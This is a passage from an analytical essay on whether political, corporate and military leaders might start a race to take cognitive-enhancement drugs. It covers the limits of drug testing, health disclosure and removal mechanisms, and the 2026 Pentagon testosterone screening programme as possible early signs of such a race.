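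Elected officials are mostly exempt from drug testing. Georgia once required candidates for high state office to pass a drug test, but the US Supreme Court struck down the law in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), partly because the state had no evidence of a drug problem among its officials. A legislature that wanted to test politicians might therefore have to wait until an enhancement race among them was visible. Chief executives rarely face tests either, unless their board asks for them.

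Leaders largely decide for themselves what to disclose about their health. *How much should voters know about lawmakers' health?* (Bullis, 2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos poll which found that most Americans think the public gets too little information on the subject. When the article appeared, Representative Tom Kean Jr. had missed nearly three months of work with an illness that the Speaker of the House would not describe. Executives can be as secretive. In January 2009, Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, blamed his weight loss on a hormone imbalance, and shareholders learned only in June, from the press, that he had had a liver transplant. Since leaders can conceal an organ transplant, disclosure rules will not reveal that they occasionally take an enhancement drug.

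As a last resort, the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet remove a president from power by declaring him unable to do the job. If the president disputes this, keeping him out of power takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. No vice-president has ever tried this, so nobody knows whether it would work in a crisis.

Politicians do call for the 25th Amendment to be invoked, usually against presidents they oppose. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, demanded Joe Biden's removal for cognitive decline in *Van Orden Calls on Vice President Harris to Invoke the 25th Amendment* (2024). Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who had first called for Donald Trump's removal in 2021, raised the amendment in *We Need to Talk About the 25th Amendment* (2026) after Trump posted an AI-generated video of an attack on an Iranian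 oil island that had not taken place. The Constitution lets Congress give the cabinet's role to another body, and The Democratic Coalition's *Tell Congress* (2026) campaigns for a bill by the Democrat Jamie Raskin that would create one. Such a commission would depend less on people the president appointed. But a president on a drug that dulled doubt might seem energetic and decisive rather than unable to do the job.

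A company's board can dismiss its head more easily, for any reason. Dismissal isn't always final. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. In practice, a board can't dismiss a founder who controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### Signs that a race was beginning

The closest thing to an official enhancement programme for commanders in 2026 is testosterone screening. In July Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of War (formerly Defense), ordered annual screening for testosterone deficiency for all personnel aged 30 and over, which includes nearly every senior officer. His order, the Department of War's *Health and Human Performance Optimization to Enhance Military Readiness* (2026), presents screening as part of "Human Performance Optimization". *The Pentagon Wants to 'Optimize'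 Service Members* (Merryman, 2026) reports that Hegseth said the programme was "not about artificial enhancement" and offered treatment only to those who needed it. But in a September speech he linked testosterone testing to the arrival of "patriotic cowboys".

Few servicemen seem to need treatment. Merryman reports that doctors had diagnosed a hormone deficiency in 0.43% of 2.8 million men, or about 12,000. Some cases must go undiagnosed, so suppose the true figure is 1%, and that a test finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 10 deficient men and about 50 healthy ones. If doctors treated everyone flagged, five in six would be healthy men, for whom the prescribed hormone would be self-enhancement.

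The programme has met resistance. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the department what evidence it had, and AACE (2026), the American association of clinical endocrinologists, called for screening and treatment to follow established guidelines. On 2 September the department issued guidance making screening compulsory for men aged 30 and over (CBS News, *Pentagon rolls out guidelines to test service members for testosterone*, 2026). It then took the draft clinical guidance offline and paused it, according to Scientific American (2026).

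None of this yet amounts to an enhancement race. *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell, on the Clinical Guidance* (Parnell, 2026) refers to a "ready, lethal fighting force" but not to hormones in Chinese or Russian officers. The situation would look more like a race if doctors began treating men with normal hormone levels, if promotion boards took an interest in the results, or if another country started a similar programme and cited the American one.

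Easier access to drugs is weaker evidence that executives, officials and commanders would face the same pressure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *RFK Jr Opens the Floodgates on Experimental Peptides, Alarming Scientists*, reported that in October the US health department told regulators not to act against pharmacies that sell six experimental peptides (short chains of amino acids). This makes the peptides easier to get and penalties less likely, but people mostly take peptides to heal faster or live longer, rather than to change how they think or feel.

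The order of events would provide better evidence. If rivalry is the cause, executives should start taking a drug after they hear that a competitor takes it, and more of them should do so in industries where rivals are closely matched than in protected ones. Annual anonymous randomised-response surveys of founders and senior officials could detect this if they asked what people think their rivals take as well as what they take themselves. If prescriptions for stimulants or testosterone rose among senior staff but not among junior staff of the same age, that would also suggest rivalry is the cause.

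Intelligence agencies might notice rivals' drug use earlier. The Stasi spied on other countries' sports research. A government that feared a drugged opponent would probably start collecting information on foreign leaders' doctors and funding research into drugs that reduce doubt. Some of that spending would be defensive, meant to help judge how an opponent might behave, so it would matter whether the government tested the drugs on its own officers.

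Leaders might also start asking for limits that bind everyone, as the cyclists reportedly asked for a lower haematocrit limit than officials had planned. If the head of an AI company offered to publish his blood tests provided his competitors did the same, that would suggest he already suspected them of using enhancements.
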